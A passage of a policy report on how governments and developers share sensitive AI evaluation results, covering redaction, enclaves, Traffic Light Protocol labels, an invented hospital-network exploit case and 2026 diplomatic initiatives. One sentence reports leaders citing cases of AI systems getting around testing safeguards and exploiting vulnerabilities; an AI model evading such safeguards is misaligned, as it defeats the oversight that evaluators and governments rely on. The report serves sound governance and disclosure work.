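Someone who has read the full record writes a short summary for the recipient or redacts the dangerous passages. The recipient sees the conclusion, its limits and perhaps the scores. The recipient cannot leak test items or attack methods because they never had them. The main drawback is the expert time required, since only a person who understands the transcripts can tell which details matter.

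The most common failure is a summary too vague to act on. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report at least whether a model crossed a set threshold, and to give AI institutes the full methods and results when these can't be made public. Redaction can also fail to hide information. A black box drawn over text in a PDF may leave the words underneath, where anyone can copy them. The remaining text may also reveal what was removed, as when a report omits a program's name but mentions that most hospitals in one country use it.

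### Delayed release

Delayed release, the staged sharing described earlier, gives a few defenders the record before everyone else. They get the information they need to fix or block a weakness while attackers learn nothing from the holder. The drawback is that everyone else has to wait for the record.

According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), delaying disclosure is useful only if attackers either don't know that the capability exists or have no access to a model that has it. Once another company releases an equally capable model and people notice, further delay only keeps the information from defenders. A patch can also end the secrecy, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed.

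### Oral briefings

In a briefing, an expert describes the record to named officials, who can ask questions but take away nothing more than notes. There is no file for them to forward or for a hacker to steal. But the expert has to repeat the briefing for each group, and somebody has to travel or set up a secure line.

The European Commission's rules for meetings on classified material have separate articles on electronic equipment and on interpreters. Both could matter to a small state, since a phone can record the briefing and an interpreter also learns the results. A more ordinary problem is that officials may misremember what they heard. An official who hears that a model took over a test network in 3 of 10 attempts may tell the minister that it can break into 30% of companies. The expert giving the briefing can prevent this by leaving one written paragraph that includes the numbers.

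### Supervised reading

The holder puts most or all of the record on a computer it controls. The recipient's expert can read the transcripts and check the reasoning in a reading room or over a remote connection that blocks copying and printing, but takes away only notes. This prevents bulk copying, so even a dishonest reader would struggle to leak the whole file.

Viewing results in a secure reading room is slow. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists secure facilities among the reasons outside scrutiny of AI has been hard to expand, along with long legal agreements and limits on what researchers may ask. A trip to a foreign reading room could take a small state's only AI specialist away for days, and a state with no specialist would gain little. Readers can also memorise a short prompt or, if they are reading remotely,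 photograph the screen.

### Portals with logs and marked copies

The holder uploads documents to a website where each official has a separate account. The website records who opened each document and when, and each copy carries a hidden mark, which could be a slight difference in wording. If six places in the text each have two possible wordings, the holder can make 2^6, or 64, different copies.

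A portal makes leakers easier to catch and may deter careless ones, but it doesn't prevent leaks. Once built, it costs little per recipient, so it suits results that go to many agencies. The holder has to keep the accounts up to date, and a break-in could expose every document at once. Paraphrasing the text removes the mark, and an extract containing only three of the six marked places would narrow 64 suspects only to eight. If a hacker steals an official's password, investigators relying on the log will suspect the wrong person.

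### Answers to specific questions

When a recipient needs only one fact, the holder can keep the record, approve the recipient's question and send back only the answer. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes software called PySyft for this purpose.

Beers and Toner describe how the video site Dailymotion let outside researchers study its algorithm in 2023 without seeing the site's data. The researchers wanted to know whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. They learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote such videos, and the process did not require an extensive legal review.

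A cyber agency could ask whether a model had exploited any program on a list of software that its country's hospitals use. It would learn about its own country's weaknesses but not about other countries'. The holder of the results would need well-organised records and staff to check each question, and the agency would have to know what to ask.

A series of answers can reveal information that no single answer would. If the agency may submit any list of programs, it can use ten questions to find which of 1,000 programs has the flaw, by halving the list each time. The holder therefore has to count the questions. It can also reject questions, as owners could in all the deployments that Beers and Toner describe. Because owners can refuse, Beers and Toner suggest laws to make them accept important research.

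The question may also be sensitive. A list of the software in a country's hospitals would help anyone planning to attack them, so the agency may not want to show it to a foreign institute.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can keep both the evaluation record and the question asked about it private. It is isolated computing hardware that runs only approved code and lets outsiders verify which code it ran.

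The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the enclave starts, the chip encrypts everything in memory, takes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs the fingerprint with a key derived from the secret. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it approved before sending its data. The enclave runs the code, sends the result to the agreed recipients, and shuts down. The company that owns the computer should not be able to read the data unless it colludes with the chip's manufacturer or finds a flaw.

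OpenMined tried this in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own models, and AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret test questions. Both sides also provided mock versions so a researcher could write the test without seeing the originals. Each side then reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. Only the researcher who started the test received the result.

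Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours. According to the trial's own, more precise account, agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds was spent waiting for the computers. Neither figure includes the time spent setting up the equipment.

The trial showed that a government institute and a developer could agree on a test and have the hardware enforce the agreement. It didn't show that either would trust the method with a real secret, because both the model and the data were public. The trial also didn't hide the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to protect. The most advanced models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model. Beers and Toner wrote that the foundational research problems had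 been solved and that scaling up was an engineering problem, but the people who ran the trial listed this kind of leak as a subject for research.

### Later enclave trials

A test with real secrets followed in 2026. Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, into an enclave, and two outside groups tested it with private prompts. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI institute used its own prompts to draw out content harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial had not reached this central milestone.

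Singapore's part is the most relevant to other small states. A government can test a model with questions about the country's language and laws without showing them to the developer, and the developer doesn't have to hand over the model. The parties decide in advance who receives the result, so it could go straight to a regulator.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement, states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper, is more cautious. The evaluators could not inspect all the code, because rewriting the model to run only on public software would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the proof of what the enclave was running. Evaluators therefore had to place some trust in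 Google, though much less than if they had typed their prompts into its ordinary service.

The model ran on a single H100, and tests across many chips are still to come. In a separate test, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight chips. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave slowed the model by about 7% in ordinary use and 33% with tools for examining its internals. The tools make the processor and the graphics chips exchange far more messages, and the enclave has to encrypt each one. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company that supplied the enclave, and the test measured speed without involving two organisations keeping secrets from each other. It suggests that large models can run in enclaves at an acceptable speed, but nobody appears to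 have published a trial that combines a model of this size with real secrets on both sides.

Enclaves can also have ordinary software flaws. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes 28 problems in WhatsApp's enclave system, eight of them severe. The system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made it run hostile code while the fingerprint still matched. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* covers the type of Google machine used in the Gemini trial. CENSUS found that the basic protections worked, but that outsiders could not fully inspect the low-level software and had to trust services run by the vendor.

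The direct computing cost of an enclave is modest, and Trask, Messing and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. A small state would still need someone who can read the code, or an outside expert it trusts to do so. NIST is working with OpenMined on research that should inform voluntary standards, which could spare each new recipient some of this work. But once a result leaves the enclave, it is no longer protected, and an official can forward it like any other document.

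### Labels for onward sharing

Cybersecurity teams mark what they send each other with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that limit onward sharing. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. Version 2.0 has been authoritative since August 2022, according to FIRST (2022), and still appears to be current. The table shows what the labels would allow a national cyber agency to do.

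| Label | Whom the agency may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody beyond the individuals who received it, or who were in the meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Its own staff who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Its own staff and its clients, if they need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Its wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

FIRST counts these as four labels because AMBER+STRICT is a narrower form of AMBER. AMBER lets a recipient share a result with clients who need to know it, but AMBER+STRICT doesn't. "Clients" means those who receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, and for a team with national responsibility it includes "stakeholders and constituents". A national cyber agency can therefore warn a hospital about an AMBER result if the hospital needs to know, but it can't do so under AMBER+STRICT.

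AMBER is harder for a bank supervisor to apply. The supervisor might not provide cybersecurity services to the banks it oversees, so it is unclear whether they count as its clients. An institute that wants the supervisor to warn banks should add a sentence permitting it to do so.

Different parts of a document can have different labels. CIRCL's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2*, guidance from a computer incident response team in Luxembourg, requires a label on each line of such a document. An institute could mark its conclusion GREEN and the details of a flaw RED, but sending them separately would be safer.

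The labels depend on recipients' good faith. They are not legally binding, according to a notice from the American cyber agency CISA, reposted by Vulners. FIRST says they are not meant to affect freedom of information laws and don't cover encryption or licensing. CERT.br (2022), Brazil's national response team, listed the problem of stopping AMBER material from becoming GREEN in practice as unsolved.

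### How originator control can block a warning

Originator control is stricter than most of these labels because the recipient has to ask before passing anything on. Under the European Commission's *Working with existing CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET UE/EU SECRET information*, the body that created classified information must consent in writing before anyone declassifies it, releases it to a country outside the EU or uses it for a new purpose. *Surveillance by intelligence services* describes the same limit on purpose among intelligence agencies. Under such a rule, a ministry that received a result to protect its own network could not use it to choose between two products.

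Within the United States government, an agency may generally pass another agency's classified information to a third agency unless the originator has marked it as requiring their approval, according to FindLaw. But sending it to a foreign government requires the originator's consent or some other legal authority, according to eCFR's *Foreign disclosure of classified information*.

The rule has a good purpose, since holders will share less information if they can't control where it goes. But Kartalova (2024), in *Trust and the Exchange of EU Classified Information*, notes that the rule is generally considered "a major impediment" to sharing intelligence in practice.

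Suppose that on a Friday evening a cyber agency receives a result showing that a new model can break into a program the country's hospitals use. The result is under originator control. The agency can protect its own computers at once, but it needs permission to warn the hospitals from the institute that sent the result, and the institute may have to ask the developer. If each takes two working days to reply, the hospitals get their warning the following Thursday. The agency could tell them to be careful without saying why, but they probably receive such advice every week. If it told them to switch off the program, they could guess the reason, so the agency would arguably have broken the rule anyway.

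The holder can avoid this by writing the warning itself before it sends the result. Intelligence agencies do this with a tearline. The secret report goes above the line, and a short text that the recipient may share more widely goes below it. For the hospitals, the text could be "Block outside access to this program until you have installed the next update." It doesn't mention AI, the model or the test. A developer can check such a sentence in minutes, and the agency can send it on Friday night.

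### An institute that writes summaries

If 40 states want a developer's results, the developer can send the full record to one trusted institute, which writes a summary for the others. The developer then has to negotiate only one agreement and worry about the security of only one set of outside computers. Under the earlier illustrative assumption that each recipient has a 1% risk of a leak, giving the full record to 40 agencies would create a 33% chance of a leak, compared with 1% for the institute alone. The summary could still leak, but that would do less harm.

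When AISI tested four leading models in 2024, it published the findings without naming the models, as Bowen and colleagues note. A ministry could learn from the findings how far the technology had advanced, but a regulator could not use them to make a decision about a particular product. A confidential summary could name the models.

The drawback is that a mistake by the institute reaches every recipient. An institute that depends on the developer for access may also be tempted to soften its wording, and the recipients would have no way of noticing. They could reduce this risk by choosing two or three experts from different states to read the full record under supervision and check the summary against it.

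### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

An urgent finding has to reach the people who can act on it, and a summary written for 40 governments may not contain what those people need. O'Brien and colleagues propose a clearing house for such cases, loosely based on how security researchers report software flaws. They interviewed 66 experts while designing it.

Anyone who discovers a dangerous capability, whether a developer, outside evaluator, independent researcher or government tester, reports it to a coordinator. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the bodies that can reduce the danger, which O'Brien and colleagues call defenders. For a cyber capability, these might include a cyber agency and software companies. For a biological one, they might include a health department and companies that make DNA to order. The aim is to give defenders as much time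 as possible before the public finds out.

In their invented example, a developer discovers partway through training that a model is far better than earlier ones at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA checks the result and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Government agencies then use the model to find weaknesses in vital systems and get them patched. A year later, a hostile state attacks with a similar model and achieves very little. The example is optimistic because it gives the defenders a year and assumes that operators install the patches.

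The coordinator would need technical expertise, good contacts, independence and very strong security, since it would be an obvious target for spies. It could receive too many reports, because companies that fear punishment for staying silent may report everything. Some people would be afraid to report at all. For example, if a model worked out classified nuclear information, the researcher who noticed could face criminal penalties for having it. O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to develop legal protection for people who report.

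The system was designed for the US government, and telling other affected governments is only one of many possible responses. Examples of recipients are the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, individual countries and international arms control groups. A small state would do better if the coordinator had a duty to notify any country at serious risk, or at least if the state had a named contact there.

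Some of this already happens without a clearing house. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with the two institutes during critical phases of testing, so the people who can fix weaknesses in a model's safeguards learn about them. When the weakness is in another company's software, someone still has to find the right team there, and a coordinator would know whom to call.

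### One finding in four versions

An invented case shows how the methods fit together. An institute tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off. In 4 of 10 attempts, the model takes over a simulated hospital network through a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access program called Farhand. Real hospitals use the affected versions, 6.0 to 6.4. Farhand's maker expects to have a patch in 12 days, and the developer plans to release the model in 20 days.

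| Version | When and how | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Day 12, TLP:CLEAR | Farhand has a serious flaw; install version 6.5 now | The attack, and the model's part in finding it |
| All partner states | Day 1, TLP:AMBER | An AI model can take over a weakly defended network through remote-access software; restrict such access, and have staff ready for an urgent update around day 12 | The names of the program and the model |
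| Named regulators | Day 1, TLP:AMBER, with permission to warn hospitals | Farhand 6.0 to 6.4 is affected; how to block outside access to it; the result of 4 in 10, with safeguards off | The steps of the attack |
| Team responsible for the fix | Day 0, TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Affected versions and the exact commands that exploited the flaw | The model's name, its scores and the elicitation method |

The team at Farhand's maker gets the most dangerous details but learns almost nothing about the model. The team can write a patch without knowing that an AI found the flaw, so the developer's unreleased model stays secret. TLP:RED would be a poor label for this report because the recipient could not show it to the colleagues who have to write the patch.

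The hardest choice is whether to name Farhand in the regulators' version. An attacker who learns the name will know where to look, and with a capable model might find the flaw within days. But hospitals can't block a program unless they know which one it is. The institute should therefore name Farhand but send this version only to countries where hospitals use it, and let the regulators pass on the instructions without the test result.

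The institute may not know every country where hospitals use the program. A state that receives the partner version could submit a list of its hospitals' remote-access software and ask whether any of it is affected. If so, the state's regulator joins the named group. One question per state should be enough, and the institute can refuse lists that look like attempts to identify the program.

The partner version mentions a network but not a hospital, because only a few companies may sell remote-access software to hospitals, and that detail could identify the vendor. It is still a pre-deployment result, so Thurnherr's framework would by default withhold it from the Network until day 20, too late for the partner states to prepare for the patch.

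Skilled attackers will be able to get a good idea of the flaw from the patch on day 12, so the public version has to name the program and urge everyone to update immediately. The institute can publish the model's name and score when the developer releases the model, and the steps of the attack later, once most users have installed the patch.

If attackers start using the flaw on day 5, the institute should abandon the schedule, send the regulators' version to all partner states, and publish Farhand's name with the instructions for blocking it. It should get the developer and Farhand's maker to agree to this on day 0, because there will be no time to negotiate on day 5.

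## What governments and developers share today

There is no public sign that any institute has shared a finding the way the one in the Farhand example did. Governments mostly share advice on how to test models, and they publish some findings. A few close allies probably also exchange confidential results but leave little public trace of it.

### What the Network's members exchange

Governments agreed to create the Network at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and its ten members launched it that November. In their mission statement, the members said they planned to develop common testing practices, which could include sharing the results of their own evaluations "as appropriate". Each member decides what is appropriate, so the statement does not require any of them to share results.

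The Network's members have since narrowed their focus to the science of evaluation and dropped the word "safety" from its name, according to AISI's February 2026 post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Britain is coordinating the Network's work in 2026.

The post lists eight points the members agree on, and several would make a shared result easier to use. The members say evaluators should write headline findings that non-specialists can understand, describe each evaluation separately, and explain what elicitation they did. They also say evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work differently from place to place. This last point matters to a government whose citizens speak a language that developers rarely test.

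All of this concerns how to write a report, but the members had not settled how much of a report to share, which AISI calls "an open question". They also disagreed about how flexible a template for reports should be. If British and Japanese results came in the same format, a ministry that received both could compare them line by line.

The members met again in Seoul in July, as the Network completed its first best-practice guidance. The AI Security Institute says the guidance is meant for third-party evaluators, so it was unlikely to settle what governments should tell each other. The Canadian paper on selective disclosure discusses that question, but presents one institute's view.

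No public document appears to show the Network's members exchanging a confidential result. Members have run joint tests, but they published the findings. In the nearest case, the American and British institutes jointly tested two unreleased models in late 2024 and published their reports after the models came out. They must have shared some information before then, but they have their own memorandum and did not need the Network to do this.

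The lack of documents is weak evidence that no confidential sharing takes place, since two institutes that exchanged secrets would be unlikely to announce it. But regular exchange among ten members would need rules on storage and onward sharing, and the Network does not seem to have published any.

### Kenya and the states without a seat

The EU's seat covers 27 countries, including France, which also has its own seat. The Network therefore includes 35 of the UN's 193 member states, directly or through the EU. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the announcement of the first meeting called the ten members "initial", which suggested that more would follow. In July 2026 the Network still had the same ten members.

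Kenya is the only African member. Its seat shows that a country can join without a large AI industry, and it gives Kenyan officials a say in what counts as a good test. They can argue for testing models in Swahili, for example, which would also help Tanzania.

Kenya does not represent its neighbours, though, and neither of the Network's 2026 posts mentions a duty to brief them. If AISI sent Kenya a confidential result under originator control, Kenya could not tell Uganda without AISI's consent. Uganda can read the Network's guidance, download AISI's free testing software and look up published findings whether or not Kenya is a member, so Kenya's membership gives it, at best, a better-informed neighbour to consult.

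Adan and colleagues raise the possibility of regional institutes, since it could be wasteful for every country to create its own just to join. The EU's seat is the closest existing example. An East African institute could serve several governments with one team, but it would need permission to brief all of them, ideally before the first result arrived.

### A proposal for tiers of membership

Adan and colleagues wrote before the Network's first meeting, when its rules had not yet been decided. They wanted institutes to share some test results, partly so that those without access to a model could learn about its risks. They expected resistance from companies, and from governments that might not want to share findings about national security with every member.

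They proposed three tiers as a way to admit more countries without giving all of them everything.

| Tier | Who would belong | What they would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI institute or equivalent body | All shared resources, full voting rights and leadership of working groups |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is still at an early stage | Some shared resources, places in working groups, no vote |
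| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Some resources and a part in particular projects, no vote |

A small secretariat would have permanent representatives from the most developed institutes, probably the American and British ones, and perhaps one to three rotating members. The Network could later add a clearing house for information, with secure procedures for exchanging technical details. Adan and colleagues compare this to how the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, helps national financial intelligence units exchange information. The Egmont Group is probably a better comparison, since it is the separate body that provides the units' secure network.

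Even core members might not receive the most sensitive material. Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes might limit methods for national security tests to countries that already share intelligence and have suitable security. Kenya could therefore have a vote without seeing how Britain tests whether a model can help with biological weapons.

A state with no AI safety work would be in the same tier as the companies whose models it is worried about. That may be fine for a working group on testing standards, where companies know a great deal, but it makes less sense for sharing a confidential finding about one of those companies.

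The tiers could also entrench existing inequality. Full access would go to countries that already have capable institutes, while those still trying to build one would get less of the material that could help them. The core members would presumably also set the conditions for promotion, since only they could vote. Adan and colleagues propose joint funding for members with few resources, which would help, but money alone would not give a new institute the experience it could gain from reading other institutes' work.

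It would be better to keep the tiers for votes and working groups, but share each result with those who need it and can protect it. A state without an AI institute may still have a secure cyber agency and dozens of hospitals that run vulnerable software. That state should get the warning even if it has no say in how to write a benchmark, while a core member that doesn't use the software can wait. Vetting each recipient would take more work than checking a membership list, but the holder of the results could do most of the security checks in advance.

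### Agreements between two governments

Norway is outside both the EU and the Network and has dealt directly with Britain. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* of 12 November 2026, the two countries' ministers for AI and digital policy agreed to explore closer cooperation between AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, including "exchanging knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems".

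This wording could cover either a confidential test result or an annual seminar, and the ministers promised only to explore the idea. More encouragingly, they want both countries' cyber authorities to take part in sharing good practice on testing. Those authorities would have to act on a warning, and they presumably have more experience handling secrets than a new AI body does.

Britain's intentions towards Canada are similarly general. In the Government of Canada's 2024 *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, ministers said they intended to advance collaboration between the two countries' institutes. Both countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so they can already exchange secrets without a special agreement on AI.

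In June 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced a different kind of agreement with France, a General Security of Information Agreement. These agreements set rules for protecting classified information that one country receives from another. They don't require either country to share anything, but if the Canadian institute wanted to send its French counterpart a classified result, the two governments might not have to negotiate first who may read it and where to store it.

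A small state that has such an agreement with a larger ally could ask whether the agreement covers evaluation results, and whether the small state's cyber agency or bank supervisor is an approved recipient.

### What developers promise governments

A developer can also send its findings directly to a government, so that no institute needs permission to pass them on. But in their published memoranda with Britain, neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic commits to handing over the results of any particular test. Anthropic also signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI institute in October 2025, so such agreements are not limited to Britain and the US.

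A government negotiating a memorandum should check what the other party must do and by when. A slide presentation after launch can satisfy a promise to "exchange information." If the memorandum instead promises to send a named office the conclusions of all cyber tests two weeks before launch, that office can plan around the date and will notice if nothing arrives.

The weakness of the direct route is that the developer is reporting on its own product. An institute can ask for the method and repeat part of the test, but a ministry without testers has to take the company's word. That is probably good enough for a warning to install updates, since a company has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its model is to a customer's hospitals, but a reassuring result deserves more suspicion.

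Japan and Britain are also large markets, and a developer may not want to negotiate with every small country in turn. Small countries could ask as a group. Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway, for example, could ask for one agreement with the same terms for all six. Their leaders have already agreed on a common position on advanced AI.

### The statement led by Norway and Finland

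On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement on controlling the most advanced models. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders point to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. According to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the statement at launch.

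The leaders want companies to be required to test models before deployment, and want them to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

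The meaning of access to trusted evaluation is unclear. In Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it means the capability to evaluate, which a country would need years to build. It could also mean receiving results from an institute that the country trusts, which would benefit a state with three AI specialists much sooner.

The leaders also asked UN members to explore a new international institution, which could bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. It could call a meeting only if someone with the test results told it that a model had crossed the threshold. Sharing the test's conclusion, the model's name and a date might be enough.

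The Hindustan Times points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The US, China, Britain and France did not sign it at launch. The absence of Britain and the US matters most for sharing results, because their institutes have tested many of the leading models before release, and a promise of access to evaluation means little unless someone can provide it.

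The initiative has continued, though, with leaders from 31 countries joining an online follow-up meeting in October, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Experts from interested states will discuss possible international mechanisms, and Romania's foreign minister offered his country's expertise to thematic groups. The experts could usefully start by asking which results the participants hold and are free to share.

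The UN is also becoming a source of public findings. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief on the day Støre and Stubb launched their statement. Asianet Newsable reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from developers and safety institutes to engage with the panel. The UN can use a public brief to explain the risks to all 193 member states at once, but not to warn one of them about an unpatched flaw in its tax portal.

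### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video, to discuss the safety of advanced AI. In the declaration that followed, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. They cite the Norwegian and Finnish statement as part of the groundwork.

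*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. The countries are France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, as did the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, whose countries are also not on the list.

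ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and to collect them in a public repository. The developers also promised to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them.

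A repository could do a lot of good if the signatories required every entry to use a standard form stating the exact model version, the settings and whether the safeguards were on, details that published results often lack. Officials in a small ministry could then compare models without searching through dozens of company reports.

ABC Color does not report an equivalent commitment for sensitive results, or who will decide which results are sensitive. If the developer decides alone, it could keep an embarrassing result out of the repository by calling it sensitive, and outsiders could not check. An AI institute that had seen the result could at least check whether it was really sensitive.

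The signatories promised to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Whether this will help with evaluation results depends on what counts as an incident. If an institute finds that an unreleased model can break into a widely used program, the result is too sensitive for a public repository, but there may be no incident to report because nobody has attacked anything yet. The signatories could close this gap by making dangerous test results reportable even without an incident, and by listing the government bodies that should receive them.

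Governments also plan to create confidential channels for whistleblowers to report serious risks. A researcher might use one if their company was hiding a bad result, but these channels would be poorly suited to giving foreign regulators routine information.

Policymakers also agreed to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. This could matter more than the repository. If a developer might have to compensate a foreign hospital for damage that a warning could have prevented, it would have a financial reason to send one. It might also become more careful about what it writes down, so the governments would need to ensure that a prompt warning did not increase a company's liability.

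Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complains that the Call lacks effective enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement included neither a timetable nor penalties, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes enforcement as unclear. The criticism seems right, but stricter enforcement would do little for foreign regulators unless the signatories also promised to share information with them.

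The table shows which governments have joined the Network and the two autumn initiatives.

| Government | Network | September statement, at launch | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finland and the Netherlands | Through the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Norway and Bahrain | No | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Australia, Kenya and Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| European Union | Yes | Commission president only | No |
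| Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US | Yes | No | No |
| China | No | No | No |

Canada is the only country that has its own seat in the Network and backed both initiatives. Norway and Bahrain have signed everything open to them but have no seat. The US and Britain have seats and the test results but have signed neither text.

Britain and Japan may still contribute without signing. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchange between countries on assessing risks, according to Libnanews. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise, and he plans to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Burnham's offer could be more useful to a small state than a British signature if it includes some of AISI's results as well as advice on testing.

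## How access to Claude Mythos was decided in 2026

Burnham can offer other countries AISI's findings only if American developers keep letting AISI test their models. During 2026, Anthropic and the US government repeatedly changed who could use the Claude Mythos models, and in September AISI did not get the newest model before its release.

A foreign government might want to use the model, see the results of others' tests, or hear a briefing from people who knew the model. The press tends to call all three "access", and also confuses the models, which have similar names.

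| Model | Announced in 2026 | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Selected partners and AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Approved organisations |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | The public, with strong safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Vetted US organisations |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | The public, with strong safeguards |

For example, ITPro writes that AISI received Mythos 5 in April, but the April model was Mythos Preview.

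### April: a few users and one published test

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Twelve American technology companies formed the core group, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

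AISI also had access to the model and published its test results within a week of the announcement. Every government could therefore read the results, although almost none could use the model.

Politico then asked officials from eight European national cyber agencies about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks, and it had not tested the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The EU's AI Office would not say whether it had access. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster that also retold Politico's report, adds that the BSI had been in contact with Anthropic about the model for some weeks before the announcement. The BSI's head said the conversations had given her agency meaningful insight into how the model worked. So Anthropic was willing to brief a foreign agency before launch without giving it the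 model, though Germany is a much bigger customer than Malta.

A spokesman for the Dutch cyber agency said that the real impact of the flaws Mythos had found was hard to verify without technical details. AISI's published findings could not provide those details, because AISI had attacked simulated networks, while the agency was asking about flaws in real software. The agency didn't necessarily need to use the model. A confidential list of the affected programs, with the severity of each flaw and the expected patch date, would have answered much of its question.

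EU law gave European authorities little help. Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market, where it would have had binding obligations. Awkwardly, this means that a developer that considers a model too dangerous to sell may owe European authorities less information about it. One exception might have applied. Under EU guidelines, a company's internal use of a model can count as putting it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service the company provides in the EU. The Commission was still examining how EU law applied.

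### May: findings and briefings

At first, the Glasswing partners could not tell companies and governments outside the programme about flaws that could affect them. Anthropic changed this on 18 May, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists regulators, industry bodies and open-source software maintainers among the permitted recipients. Partners still had to follow responsible disclosure norms, which usually means giving the maintainer time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

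Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality at the outset. That is plausible, because software companies are reluctant to have flaws in their products discussed elsewhere. It also means that a regulator may need agreement from a company it has never dealt with, as well as from the developer. Allowing partners to share their findings was probably worth more to small states than a few extra places in the programme. But partners had no duty to share them, so JPMorganChase could now choose whether to warn a bank supervisor in a country where it has no branch.

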